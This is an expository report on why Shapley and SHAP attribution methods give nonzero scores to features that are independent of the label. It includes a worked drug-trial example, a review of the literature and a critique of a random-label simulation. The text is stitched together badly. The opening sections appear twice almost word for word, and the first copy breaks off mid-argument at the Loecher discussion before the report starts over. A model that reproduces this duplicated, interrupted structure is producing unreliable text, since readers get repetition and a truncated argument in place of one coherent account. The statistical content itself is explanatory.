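# Nonzero attribution scores for features that are independent of the label

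## What a score of zero is supposed to mean

An attribution score measures how much one input contributed to a predictive model's result. Analysts compute these scores for models that grade loan applications or diagnose disease, and scientists increasingly compute them to learn about what the model predicts. An easy way to check any scoring method is to try it on a problem with a known answer. If coin tosses produced the outcome, no input contributed anything, so every score should be zero. Most methods return small positive or negative numbers instead, and a few return large ones. Whether those numbers are mistakes depends on what zero is supposed to mean, and people use it to mean at least three different things.

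### A classifier fitted to coin tosses

In a drug trial with forty patients, a fair coin decides whether each patient gets the drug or a placebo. An analyst records whether each patient smokes and whether they are over 65. These two facts are the features. The label, which the analyst wants to predict, is whether the patient got the drug or the placebo. The forty patients' records are the training data, and records of any other patients are unseen data.

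A classifier is a function that takes a patient's feature values and returns a probability for each possible label. The simplest one just looks up what happened to similar patients in the training data:

| Smoker | Over 65 | Patients | Got the drug | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| yes | no | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |

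The last column is the estimated probability that a patient of that kind got the drug. On the forty training patients, the classifier's average squared error is 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 from always guessing 0.5. On new patients with the same mix of features, its expected squared error is 0.255, slightly worse than the constant guess, because it has fit patterns in the training patients' coin tosses that will not recur.

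### The Shapley formula, worked through

Many attribution methods rest on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the joint earnings of a group among its members. In the machine-learning version the features are the members and the model's output is what they earn. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

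Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, with size $|S|$. The group's value, $v(S)$, is how far the output moves from its average when only the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket is therefore what feature $i$ adds to the group. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are lined up in random order. The Shapley value is the average of what a feature adds over all possible orders. SHAP is the family of methods that apply this rule to a fitted model's predictions.

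The formula doesn't specify how to leave a feature out. A fitted classifier needs a value for every feature, so the method has to simulate a feature's absence. This is common practice well beyond SHAP. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) brings 26 explanation methods under the idea of simulated removal. For example, *Assessment of the influence of features on a classification problem* (Davila-Pena, García-Jurado and Casas-Méndez, 2021) averages the classifier's output over every possible value of the missing features, with equal weight on each, and subtracts the average over all combinations.

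The output for a smoker over 65 is 0.6, and the average over all four rows of the table is 0.5. With only smoking known, the output averages (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55, so $v$ is 0.05. With only age known, it averages (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5, so $v$ is 0. With both known, $v$ is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Each feature's score is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders, weighted equally. Smoking adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so it scores 0.075. Age adds 0 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so it scores 0.025. The two scores add up to 0.1, the difference between this patient's output and the average.

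These are local scores, each of which applies to a single prediction. A global score summarises a feature over many predictions, usually by averaging the absolute values of its local scores. Smoking has local scores of 0.075, 0.025, −0.025 and −0.075 for the four kinds of patient, so its global score is 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.025 for age.

Davila-Pena and colleagues use something in between, which they call an influence measure. It is the average of a feature's local scores over the training rows that share one value of that feature and one label. Among the patients who got the drug, being a smoker scores about 0.052 and being a non-smoker about −0.047, even though a coin flip decided who got the drug. In their own experiment with random labels, which had four features and a thousand rows, the scores were smaller but still not zero.

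### Independence, non-use and causal irrelevance

Someone who says that smoking "has nothing to do with" the label in this trial could be making any of three separate claims.

Independence is a claim about the population. In a trial that assigns a drug by coin toss, it means that smokers get the drug exactly as often as non-smokers among all patients who might have entered. Non-use is a claim about the fitted model, that changing the smoking entry while holding everything else fixed never changes the output. Causal irrelevance is a claim about the world, that persuading a patient to give up smoking before the trial would not have changed the result of the coin toss.

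In the trial, independence and causal irrelevance both hold because a coin toss decided each patient's label, but non-use fails, because switching a patient over 65 from non-smoker to smoker moves the output from 0.4 to 0.6. The analyst fitted the table correctly, and it gives the right shares for these forty people. Those shares vary by chance, since ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. The classifier would ignore smoking only if smokers and non-smokers had identical label counts within each age group. With ten patients in each cell, the chance of that is about 3 in 100. A fitted model here will normally make some use of a noise feature (one generated independently of the label and of the other features).

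A score of zero also isn't always evidence that a feature is independent of the label. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that changes the spread of a numerical label but not its average. The best possible model under squared error predicts the average, so it ignores the feature even though the feature and label are dependent.

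*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example of dependence without causal influence. Diabetes raises a patient's blood glucose reading, and so does breakfast. The reading is therefore informative about diabetes. The test for causal influence is a hypothetical intervention, which the paper defines as fixing a variable at a chosen value and cutting it off from its usual causes. Fixing the glucose reading this way does nothing to the patient's diabetes. Breakfast is independent of diabetes in this example, but a good model will use it to correct the glucose reading, which makes breakfast a suppressor variable.

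Conversely, Ewald and colleagues show that two features can each be independent of the label by themselves but predict it perfectly together. In their example, the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair binary features is 1. If the features produce the label, flipping either one always flips the label. A noise feature therefore has to be independent of the label and all the other features taken together, and checking it against each of them separately is not enough. Drawing the label without reference to any feature meets this requirement.

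Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend a causal reading of Shapley scores in which the causes are the numbers fed into the algorithm and the effect is its output. They explicitly set aside causal relations among the real-world features. In this report's terms, their claim is about whether the model uses a feature. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes up part of what they leave out, objecting that the usual scores ignore how a change in one real-world feature may cause a change in another. It still explains the model's prediction.

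### What the dummy property guarantees

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. One of them, the dummy property, requires that a feature get a score of exactly zero if adding it to a group never changes the group's value. In symbols, if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ that leaves out $i$, then $\phi_i=0$. This follows from the formula because every difference $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ in it is then zero.

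People usually want the property to hold for the model itself, so that a feature the model doesn't use scores zero. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that this isn't guaranteed, because the property concerns the value function $v$, which depends on how the method removes features as well as on the model. With equal-weight averaging, an unused feature does score zero for every prediction, because fixing the feature or averaging over it makes no difference to the output. The same is true of averaging over the values in the data regardless of the features already known (marginal averaging), and of swapping in the values of one fixed reference case.

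Conditional averaging, which fills in the missing features only from cases that match the known ones, can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues take the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. The model ignores $x_2$, but learning that $x_2=1$ reveals that $x_1=1$, which raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. So $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, and its score is the average, 0.25. Janzing and colleagues prefer marginal averaging because it gives $x_2$ a score of zero.

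The choice of averaging also changes the scores of features that the model does use. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) score a hiring model that recommends every man and no woman. For a male applicant who is a good lifter, being male scores 0.50 with equal weights and 0.10 with marginal averaging. With conditional averaging, being male and lifting ability each score 0.05, even though the model ignores lifting ability. Sundararajan and Najmi also found this effect with real data. They fitted a linear model to data on diabetes patients, and conditional averaging gave nonzero scores to the seven of ten features that the model didn't use. In the drug trial, the three kinds of averaging agree because all four combinations are equally common.

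So with a suitable way of removing features, a feature the model doesn't use always scores zero, but the converse is false. For a single prediction, a feature the model uses can add 0.05 in one order and subtract 0.05 in the other, giving a score of zero. Zeros on every row of data are stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, but still not proof. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function of two features whose data points all lie on a ring. One feature's SHAP score is zero everywhere on the ring, although the function varies with that feature. This is possible because marginal averaging evaluates the function at points off the ring, where it can take whatever values make the contributions cancel. Their remedy is to consider every combination of the features' individual values,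 including combinations that don't occur in the data. They prove that a feature scores zero at every point in this larger set if and only if the function can be computed without the feature. In practice, an analyst can apply this remedy by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores.

A zero can also come from a lack of evidence. In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) define a dummy feature on a dataset instead of on a model. A feature is a dummy if no two rows that differ only in that feature have different outcomes. They note that real data may contain no two rows that differ in only one feature. Every feature is then a dummy, and a measure with the dummy property must give them all a score of zero.

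The dummy property sets no requirement for noise features as such, which is the larger gap for this report. It applies to smoking in the drug trial only if the fitted classifier ignores smoking, and this classifier uses it.

### The same number, right and wrong

I think Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, correctly answers whether scores like the 0.075 for smoking are errors, though his subject is narrower.

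## What a score of zero is supposed to mean

An attribution score measures how much one input of a predictive model contributed to a result. Analysts use these scores for models that grade loan applications or diagnose disease, and scientists increasingly use them to learn about the thing the model predicts. An easy way to check a scoring method is to give it a problem with a known answer. If coin tosses produced the outcome, no input contributed anything and every score should be zero. Most methods return small positive or negative numbers instead, and a few return large ones. Whether those numbers are mistakes depends on what zero is supposed to mean, and people use it to mean at least three different things.

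### A classifier fitted to coin tosses

In a hypothetical drug trial with forty patients, a fair coin decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo. An analyst records whether each patient smokes and whether they are over 65. These two facts are the features, and the label the analyst wants to predict is whether the patient got the drug or the placebo. The forty patients' records are the training data, and any other patient belongs to the unseen data.

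A classifier is a function that takes a patient's feature values and returns a probability for each possible label. The simplest one just looks up what happened to similar patients in the training data:

| Smoker | Over 65 | Patients | Got the drug | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| yes | no | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |

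The last column is the estimated probability that a patient of that kind got the drug. On the forty training patients, the classifier's average squared error is 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 from a constant guess of 0.5. On new patients with the same mix of features, its expected error is 0.255, slightly worse than the constant guess, because it has learned patterns in the coin tosses that will not recur.

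### The Shapley formula, worked through

Many attribution methods rest on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the joint earnings of a group among its members. In the machine-learning version the features are the members and the model's output is what they earn. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

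Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the size of that group. The value of the group, $v(S)$, is how far the output moves from its average when only the features in $S$ are available, so the square bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the group. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features line up in random order. The Shapley value is the average of what a feature adds over all possible orders. SHAP is the family of methods that apply this rule to a fitted model's predictions.

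The formula does not specify how to compute the classifier's output when a feature is absent. A fitted classifier generally needs a value for every feature, so the method has to simulate the absence. Many methods besides SHAP do this, and *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods in terms of simulated removal. *Assessment of the influence of features on a classification problem* (Davila-Pena, García-Jurado and Casas-Méndez, 2021) uses one approach, which averages the classifier's output over every possible value of the missing features, with equal weight on each, and subtracts the average over all combinations of feature values.

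The output for a smoker over 65 is 0.6, and the average over all four rows of the table is 0.5. With only smoking known, the output averages (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55, so $v$ is 0.05. With only age known, it averages (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5, so $v$ is 0. With both known, $v$ is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The features can be added in two orders, each with weight one half. Smoking adds 0.05 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, so it scores 0.075. Age adds 0 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, so it scores 0.025. The two scores add up to 0.1, the difference between this patient's output and the average.

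These are local scores, each of which applies to a single prediction. A global score summarises a feature over many predictions, usually as the average of the absolute values of its local scores. Smoking has local scores of 0.075, 0.025, −0.025 and −0.075 for the four kinds of patient, so its global score is 0.05. The same calculation gives age a global score of 0.025.

Davila-Pena and colleagues use something in between, which they call an influence measure. They average a feature's local scores over the training rows that share one value of that feature and one label. Among the patients who got the drug, being a smoker then scores about 0.052 and being a non-smoker about −0.047, though both scores result from coin flips. In their own experiment with random labels, four features and a thousand rows, the scores were smaller but still mostly nonzero.

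### Independence, non-use and causal irrelevance

The statement that smoking "has nothing to do with" the label in this trial can mean three separate claims.

Independence is a claim about the population. It means that, among all patients who might have entered the trial, smokers get the drug exactly as often as non-smokers. Non-use is a claim about the fitted model. It means that changing the smoking entry while holding everything else fixed never changes the output. Causal irrelevance is a claim about the world. It means that persuading a patient to give up smoking before the trial would not have changed the patient's chance of getting the drug.

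In the trial, independence and causal irrelevance both hold, because a coin decided. Non-use fails, because switching a patient over 65 from non-smoker to smoker moves the output from 0.4 to 0.6. The analyst fitted the table correctly, and it gives the right shares for these forty people, but ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. For this classifier to ignore smoking, smokers and non-smokers would need identical counts both among the younger patients and among the older ones. With ten patients in each cell, the chance of that is about 3 in 100. So a classifier fitted as a table like this one normally makes some use of a noise feature (one generated independently of the label and of the other features).

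A feature can also score zero when it and the label are dependent. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that changes the spread of a numerical label but not its average. The best possible model under squared error predicts the average, so it ignores the feature. A score of zero from that model would be no evidence of independence.

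*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example of dependence without causal influence. Diabetes and breakfast both raise a patient's blood glucose reading. The reading is informative about diabetes but does not cause it. The paper defines an intervention as fixing a variable at a chosen value and cutting it off from its usual causes, and fixing the glucose reading in this way would not change the patient's diabetes. Breakfast is independent of diabetes in this example, but a good model will use it to correct the glucose reading, which makes breakfast a suppressor variable.

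A feature can also be independent of the label by itself and still help predict it. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a label that is 1 when exactly one of two fair binary features is 1. Each feature alone is independent of the label, but the pair predicts it perfectly. If the features produce the label, flipping either one always flips the label. A noise feature therefore has to be independent of the label and all the other features taken together. Checking it against the label alone and against each other feature alone is not enough. Drawing the label without reference to any feature rules this case out.

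"Causal" can mean different things in this literature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend a causal reading of Shapley scores in which the causes are the numbers fed into the algorithm and the effect is its output. They explicitly set aside causal relations among the real-world features, so their claim is about whether the algorithm uses a feature. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) considers some of those relations, because in the real world a change in one feature may cause a change in another, but it still explains the model's prediction.

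### What the dummy property guarantees

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets a certain set of four conditions. One of these, the dummy property, requires that a feature which never changes the value of any group gets a score of exactly zero. In symbols, if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ that leaves out $i$, then $\phi_i=0$. This follows from the formula, since every difference $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ in it is then zero.

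People usually want a feature that the model doesn't use to score zero. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this doesn't follow automatically. Shapley values guarantee a score of zero to a feature that never changes the value function $v$, and $v$ depends on how the method removes features as well as on the model. With equal-weight averaging, an unused feature does score zero for every prediction, because fixing it or averaging over it makes no difference to the output. The same is true of marginal averaging, which averages over the values in the data regardless of the features already known, and of replacing removed features with the values of one fixed reference case.

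Conditional averaging, which fills in the missing features only from cases that match the known ones, can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues take the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. The model ignores $x_2$, but anyone who learns that $x_2=1$ also knows that $x_1=1$, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. $x_2$ therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, and its score is the average, 0.25. Marginal averaging gives $x_2$ a score of zero, which is a large part of their case for preferring that method.

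The choice also changes the scores of features that the model does use. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) score a hiring model that recommends every man and no woman. For a male applicant who is a good lifter, being male scores 0.50 with equal weights and 0.10 with marginal averaging. With conditional averaging, it scores 0.05, and so does lifting ability, which the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to real data on diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional averaging gave the other seven nonzero scores too. In the drug trial, the three kinds of averaging agree because all four combinations are equally common.

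So with a suitable way of removing features, a feature the model doesn't use always scores zero, but a feature that scores zero may still be used. For a single prediction, a feature can add 0.05 in one order and subtract 0.05 in the other, which averages to zero. Zeros on every row of data are better evidence that a feature is unused, but still not proof. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function of two features whose data points all lie on a ring. One feature's SHAP score is zero everywhere on the ring, although the function varies with that feature. This is possible because marginal averaging also evaluates the function at points off the ring, where its values can be chosen to make the contributions cancel. Their solution is to consider every combination of the values the features take separately,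 including combinations that don't occur in the data. They prove that a feature's score is zero at every point in this larger set if and only if the function can be computed there without the feature. In practice, an analyst can do this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores.

A zero can also come from a lack of evidence. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) defines a dummy feature on a dataset instead of on a model. A feature is a dummy if no two rows that differ only in that feature have different outcomes. The paper notes that real data may contain no two rows that differ only in that feature. The feature then counts as a dummy by default, and a measure with the dummy property has to give it a score of zero.

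The dummy property does not cover a feature just because it is noise, which is the larger gap when labels are random. It would cover smoking in the drug trial only if the fitted classifier did not use smoking, but it does.

### The same number, right and wrong

Whether the 0.075 for smoking is an error depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, makes this distinction for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. In these forests, uninformative features with many distinct values tend to get inflated scores. Loecher counts this as a bias only when the analyst wants to learn about relationships in the data. If the analyst wants to understand the forest itself, the score is a true effect, because the trees do split on those features more often.

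The right score in the trial also depends on the question. If a regulator asks whether the coin favoured smokers, the right answer is zero. A colleague who asks why the classifier returned 0.6 for this patient instead of 0.5 needs the score of 0.075, because a zero would leave most of the gap unexplained. Loecher adds that any importance measure will be biased for one of the two questions unless the model represents the underlying relationship perfectly.

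In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues discuss a similar choice, between marginal and conditional averaging. They argue that it depends on the application, and give credit risk and biological discovery as contrasting cases. That choice doesn't help here. Both methods give smoking a score of 0.075, because both average the output of a classifier that has already fitted chance patterns in its training sample.

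A feature that is independent of the label can get a nonzero score even when the model is tested on an unlimited supply of fresh labels. Ewald and colleagues consider an independent label and feature, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model that returns the feature's value as its prediction. The model's expected squared error is 2, while a constant guess of 0 has an expected squared error of 1. A score that measures how much the feature reduces the error is therefore −1, with no sampling error. This score is correct and useful as a description of the model, which would do better without the feature. In a random-label simulation, the experimenter decides how the labels are generated and so knows whether they depend on the feature, but finding out whether the model uses the feature still requires examining the model.

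## A simulation with random labels, step by step

In a random-label simulation, an experimenter makes a table of feature values, assigns each row a label without using those values, fits a classifier and computes the scores. The labels don't depend on the features, so a nonzero score can only come from chance or from the method. The choices made at each step determine what can be learned from the scores. Davila-Pena and colleagues ran one simulation of this kind and two with informative features, and published every score, so this section uses their experiments as the full example after explaining the choices.

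### Drawing a label or shuffling a real one

The simplest random label is a coin toss for each row. Every feature is then independent of the label and causally irrelevant to it. Each feature is also irrelevant in two further senses, which Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define in *Null importance*: it adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, and removing it does not reduce the accuracy of the best available model. We therefore know in advance that the right score is zero, whichever of these four kinds of irrelevance the score is meant to reflect. The fitted classifier may still use a feature, as in the drug trial.

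The alternative is to shuffle the label column of a real dataset. This preserves the features' correlations and uneven distributions, and the number of rows with each label. The scores then show what the analyst's procedure returns on that dataset when the features are unrelated to the label. Invented data can't show that, but they let the experimenter vary the number of rows or features. Shuffling assumes that the rows are interchangeable. If one patient has ten rows with the same label, an ordinary shuffle scatters those labels among other patients, and the chance scores may come out too small.

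With either kind of label, the experimenter has to refit the classifier after changing the labels. SHAP scores depend only on the fitted model and the feature values, so shuffling the labels without refitting leaves every score unchanged.

The share of rows with each label also affects the scores. Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez (2024), in *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, scored three classifiers on records of 17,565 people in US car crashes, 777 of whom died. Their measure counts how often a change in one feature goes with a change in the predicted class. One classifier, a support vector machine, predicted survival for everybody, so all ten features scored zero. On a smaller sample with 777 deaths and 777 survivors, eight of the ten features had nonzero scores for the same type of classifier. With a random label that was 1 in only 4% of rows,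 every feature would probably score zero again, and the measure would seem to pass the test perfectly. An experimenter should therefore check that the classifier predicts both labels before trusting a zero.

Another option is to shuffle a feature and leave the label unchanged. González (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, using 199 protein fragments from tumours. The label is whether a fragment provoked an immune response, and one of the features is the gene it came from, which has 173 distinct values. González shuffled the three categorical columns, refitted twelve types of classifier, recomputed the SHAP scores and repeated this five times. González calls this a "shuffled-label control", but the shuffled labels are category names, such as genes, and the immune response was not shuffled.

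In four of the twelve classifiers, the real gene column accounted for between 69% and 82% of the total SHAP score, and the shuffled column accounted for almost exactly the same share. This kind of shuffle puts a known noise feature into an otherwise real problem, which is closer to an analyst's situation than a dataset with no signal. However, González shuffled all three columns in the same runs, and one of them (the variant of the immune molecule that displays the fragment) was informative. Shares add to 100%, so removing the signal from one column can change another column's share even if that second column's score stays the same. Shuffling the gene column alone and recording the scores themselves would avoid this problem.

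### All noise, or noise beside signal

The experimenter also needs a positive control, which is a simulation where some features do determine the label. Without one, the experimenter can't detect a measure that gives zero to everything, because zero is the correct score when every feature is noise. The positive control also provides a scale, since a score of 0.02 for a noise feature means little without an informative feature's score for comparison.

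Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a large positive control for *RoSHAP*, their method for ranking features. They generated 600 binary labels, then 10 features whose average differs between the two classes and 990 whose distribution is the same for both. They fitted XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. In a single ordinary run, the informative feature with the largest difference got a SHAP score of zero, which a simulation with only noise features could not have revealed.

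The number of noise features can also affect the result. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) reports that many noise features can distort the SHAP ranking of features that strongly predict the output. The paper speculates that each extra noise feature gives a deep network another chance to reduce its training error by exploiting a coincidence. This effect is visible only when the number of noise features varies, so it is worth trying several values.

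Informative features should be independent of each other unless the experimenter has worked out the correct scores for dependent ones. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and $X_3$ affects the label. A model that has $X_3$ gains nothing from $X_1$. But a Shapley value based on prediction error still gives $X_1$ a nonzero score, because $X_1$ can improve predictions when $X_3$ is missing from the group of features. An experimenter who expected a score of zero would wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

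The random-label run is still needed alongside a positive control, because noise features may score closer to zero in the positive control than in the random-label run. In the positive control, informative features explain part of the label, which leaves less unexplained variation for a noise feature to match by chance.

### Features, rows and repetitions

Binary features are the easiest to check by hand. Four of them have 16 combinations of values, so 1,000 rows give about 62 rows per combination. Four features with three values each have 81 combinations, so the same 1,000 rows give only about 12 per combination. Switching from two values to three therefore also leaves fewer rows per combination, and an experimenter can't tell which change moved the scores. The comparison is fairer when features in the same dataset have different numbers of values, a design that a later section covers.

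Running the simulation at three sample sizes, each four times the last (for example, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 rows), is enough to see whether the scores tend to shrink as the sample grows. A single sample size only shows how large the scores are at that size.

Repeating a random-label simulation means drawing new labels, refitting the classifier and computing new scores. Without repeats, an experimenter can't tell whether a method is consistently wrong or the result came from an unlucky draw of labels. Many classifiers also add randomness. A random forest, for example, trains each tree on a random sample of the rows, so two forests fitted to identical data can give different scores. Refitting the classifier a few times to the same labels shows how much of the variation comes from the classifier.

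Xiang and colleagues compared different numbers of refits. Each refit used a new sample of rows from the same dataset and scored the rows left out. With 1,000 refits, their method ranked eight of the ten informative features in the top 12, and the lowest of the ten came 85th out of 1,000. With 10 refits, eight were still in the top 12, but the lowest came 317th. So ten refits were enough to find the strong features but not to rank the weakest well. All these refits reuse the same 600 labelled rows. If a noise feature correlates with the label by chance in those rows, it will also do so in most of the resamples. More refits won't remove that correlation, but a simulation can generate new labels.

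The experimenter should keep each score with its sign. If the method is right on average, positive and negative scores cancel over many repeats, but the average of their absolute values stays above zero. Raw scores are also safer than standardised ones. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), which studies features extracted from language models, shuffled the labels 200 times and compared a feature's average activation between groups. Dividing this difference by the feature's spread made it look larger under random labels than under the real ones, so the paper used the raw difference for its test.

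### Which rows to score

Whether an analyst scores the training rows or new ones matters more for some kinds of score than for others. In the drug trial, the average scores of 0.052 for smokers and −0.047 for non-smokers cover the training patients who got the drug, and groups that by chance got the drug more often are overrepresented among those patients. New patients have new coin tosses, so their averages would be 0.050 and −0.050. Scoring new rows removes this small upward shift but leaves nearly all of the score, because the classifier still uses smoking.

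If the score measures accuracy instead, the features' combined contribution is positive for the training patients, where the same classifier did better than a constant guess, and negative for new patients, where it did worse. Computing the scores on both sets and reporting them separately shows which kind of score was used.

### The random-label experiment of Davila-Pena and colleagues

The influence measure from the drug trial averages Shapley values over the training rows that share a feature value and a label. In symbols, the value $a$ of feature $j$ gets this score for the label $b$:

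$$I_j(a,b)=\frac{1}{n_{a,b}}\sum_{i:\;x_{ij}=a,\;y_i=b}\phi_j(x_i,b)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in row $i$, $y_i$ is that row's label, and $n_{a,b}$ is the number of rows in the average. The term $\phi_j(x_i,b)$ is the feature's Shapley value, with equal-weight averaging, for the classifier's estimated probability of label $b$ in that row. A positive score means that the feature raised this probability on average across these rows.

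Davila-Pena and colleagues prove that only this measure meets two conditions. First, the scores add up to the average gap between the classifier's output with the features known and its output with none known. Second, leaving out feature A changes B's score by as much as leaving out B changes A's, a condition called balanced contributions. Both conditions concern how to divide the classifier's output, and neither requires a score of zero for a feature that is independent of the label, so the proof can't replace a simulation.

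Their random-label simulation has 1,000 rows and four binary features, each equal to 1 with probability one half. The label is also 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the features. They fitted a random forest and scored the training rows with label 1:

| Feature | Value | Feature's score | Total for all four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | −0.009 | −0.001 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
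| $X_2$ | 0 | −0.019 | −0.012 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | −0.002 | 0.007 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | −0.003 | 0.002 |
| $X_4$ | 1 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

None of the eight scores is zero, and $X_2$ has the two largest. The last column adds up the scores of all four features over the same rows. For each feature, the two entries in this column average between 0.007 and 0.009, which is the upward shift that comes from scoring training rows. The corresponding shift in the drug trial was 0.010.

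### The two simulations with informative features

In the first positive control, the rows and features follow the same design, but the label equals $X_1$ in half of the rows and $X_2$ in the other half. The paper reports the scores but doesn't work out the correct values, which follow from the true probability of label 1, $(X_1+X_2)/2$. Changing $X_1$ from 0 to 1 raises this probability by 0.5 whatever the other features are, so the correct score is −0.25 when $X_1$ is 0 and 0.25 when it is 1. The same goes for $X_2$, and the other two features should score zero.

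| Feature | Value | Right score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | −0.25 | −0.250 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.247 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | −0.25 | −0.260 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.260 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0.000 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 0 | −0.010 |
| $X_4$ | 1 | 0 | 0.010 |

Every score is within 0.01 of the right answer, which is good evidence that the measure can find a strong signal and that its sign means what it should. The noise features also score closer to zero than $X_2$ did with random labels. That may be luck, but there is a reason to expect it. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree, which is half the time, the label is certain, so it has no random variation for a noise feature to match by chance.

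The second positive control uses features that take the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The label copies $X_1$ in a third of the rows and $X_2$ in the rest. The scores are again for label 1, so for both informative features, the value 1 should get a positive score and the values 0 and 2 should get negative scores. A similar calculation to the previous one gives the correct scores.

| Feature | Value | Right score | Reported score |
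|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | −0.111 | −0.091 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.222 | 0.233 |
| $X_1$ | 2 | −0.111 | −0.120 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | −0.222 | −0.172 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 0.444 | 0.445 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | −0.222 | −0.245 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0 | −0.012 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0.012 |
| $X_3$ | 2 | 0 | 0.016 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| $X_4$ | 1 | 0 | −0.041 |
| $X_4$ | 2 | 0 | 0.020 |

The errors are larger here. The noise feature $X_4$ gets scores of 0.042 and −0.041, and the score for $X_2=0$ is off by 0.050. The measure still ranks $X_2$ and $X_1$ highest, but by a smaller margin. $X_4$'s score of 0.042 is nearly half the size of the score for $X_1=0$ (−0.091), which reflects a real effect.

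### Are the results "as expected"?

Davila-Pena and colleagues describe the random-label scores as "as expected" because the scores barely differ when a feature's value changes. I think they are probably right. A score of 0.023 is less than a tenth of what an informative feature gets in the matching positive control, and the next section shows that chance alone produces scores of about this size with 1,000 rows. But the experiment doesn't establish that the scores are as expected. The paper doesn't specify how large a difference would have been unexpected, and it reports one draw of each design with no standard error. The 2022 journal version has the same tables.

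All four features score below zero at the value 0 and above zero at the value 1. If the directions are independent coin tosses, all four agree one time in eight, so this pattern is unremarkable. But a programming error that favoured the value 1 would also produce it, and only repeated draws could rule that out.

The paper also applies a stricter standard to the competing measure of Datta and colleagues. It notes that this measure gives all four features the same score, but objects that one would expect zero because the label is independent of the features. That standard is right, because the paper aims to learn about the population and not just the classifier. By the same standard, the scores in the paper's own table are also errors, though small ones.

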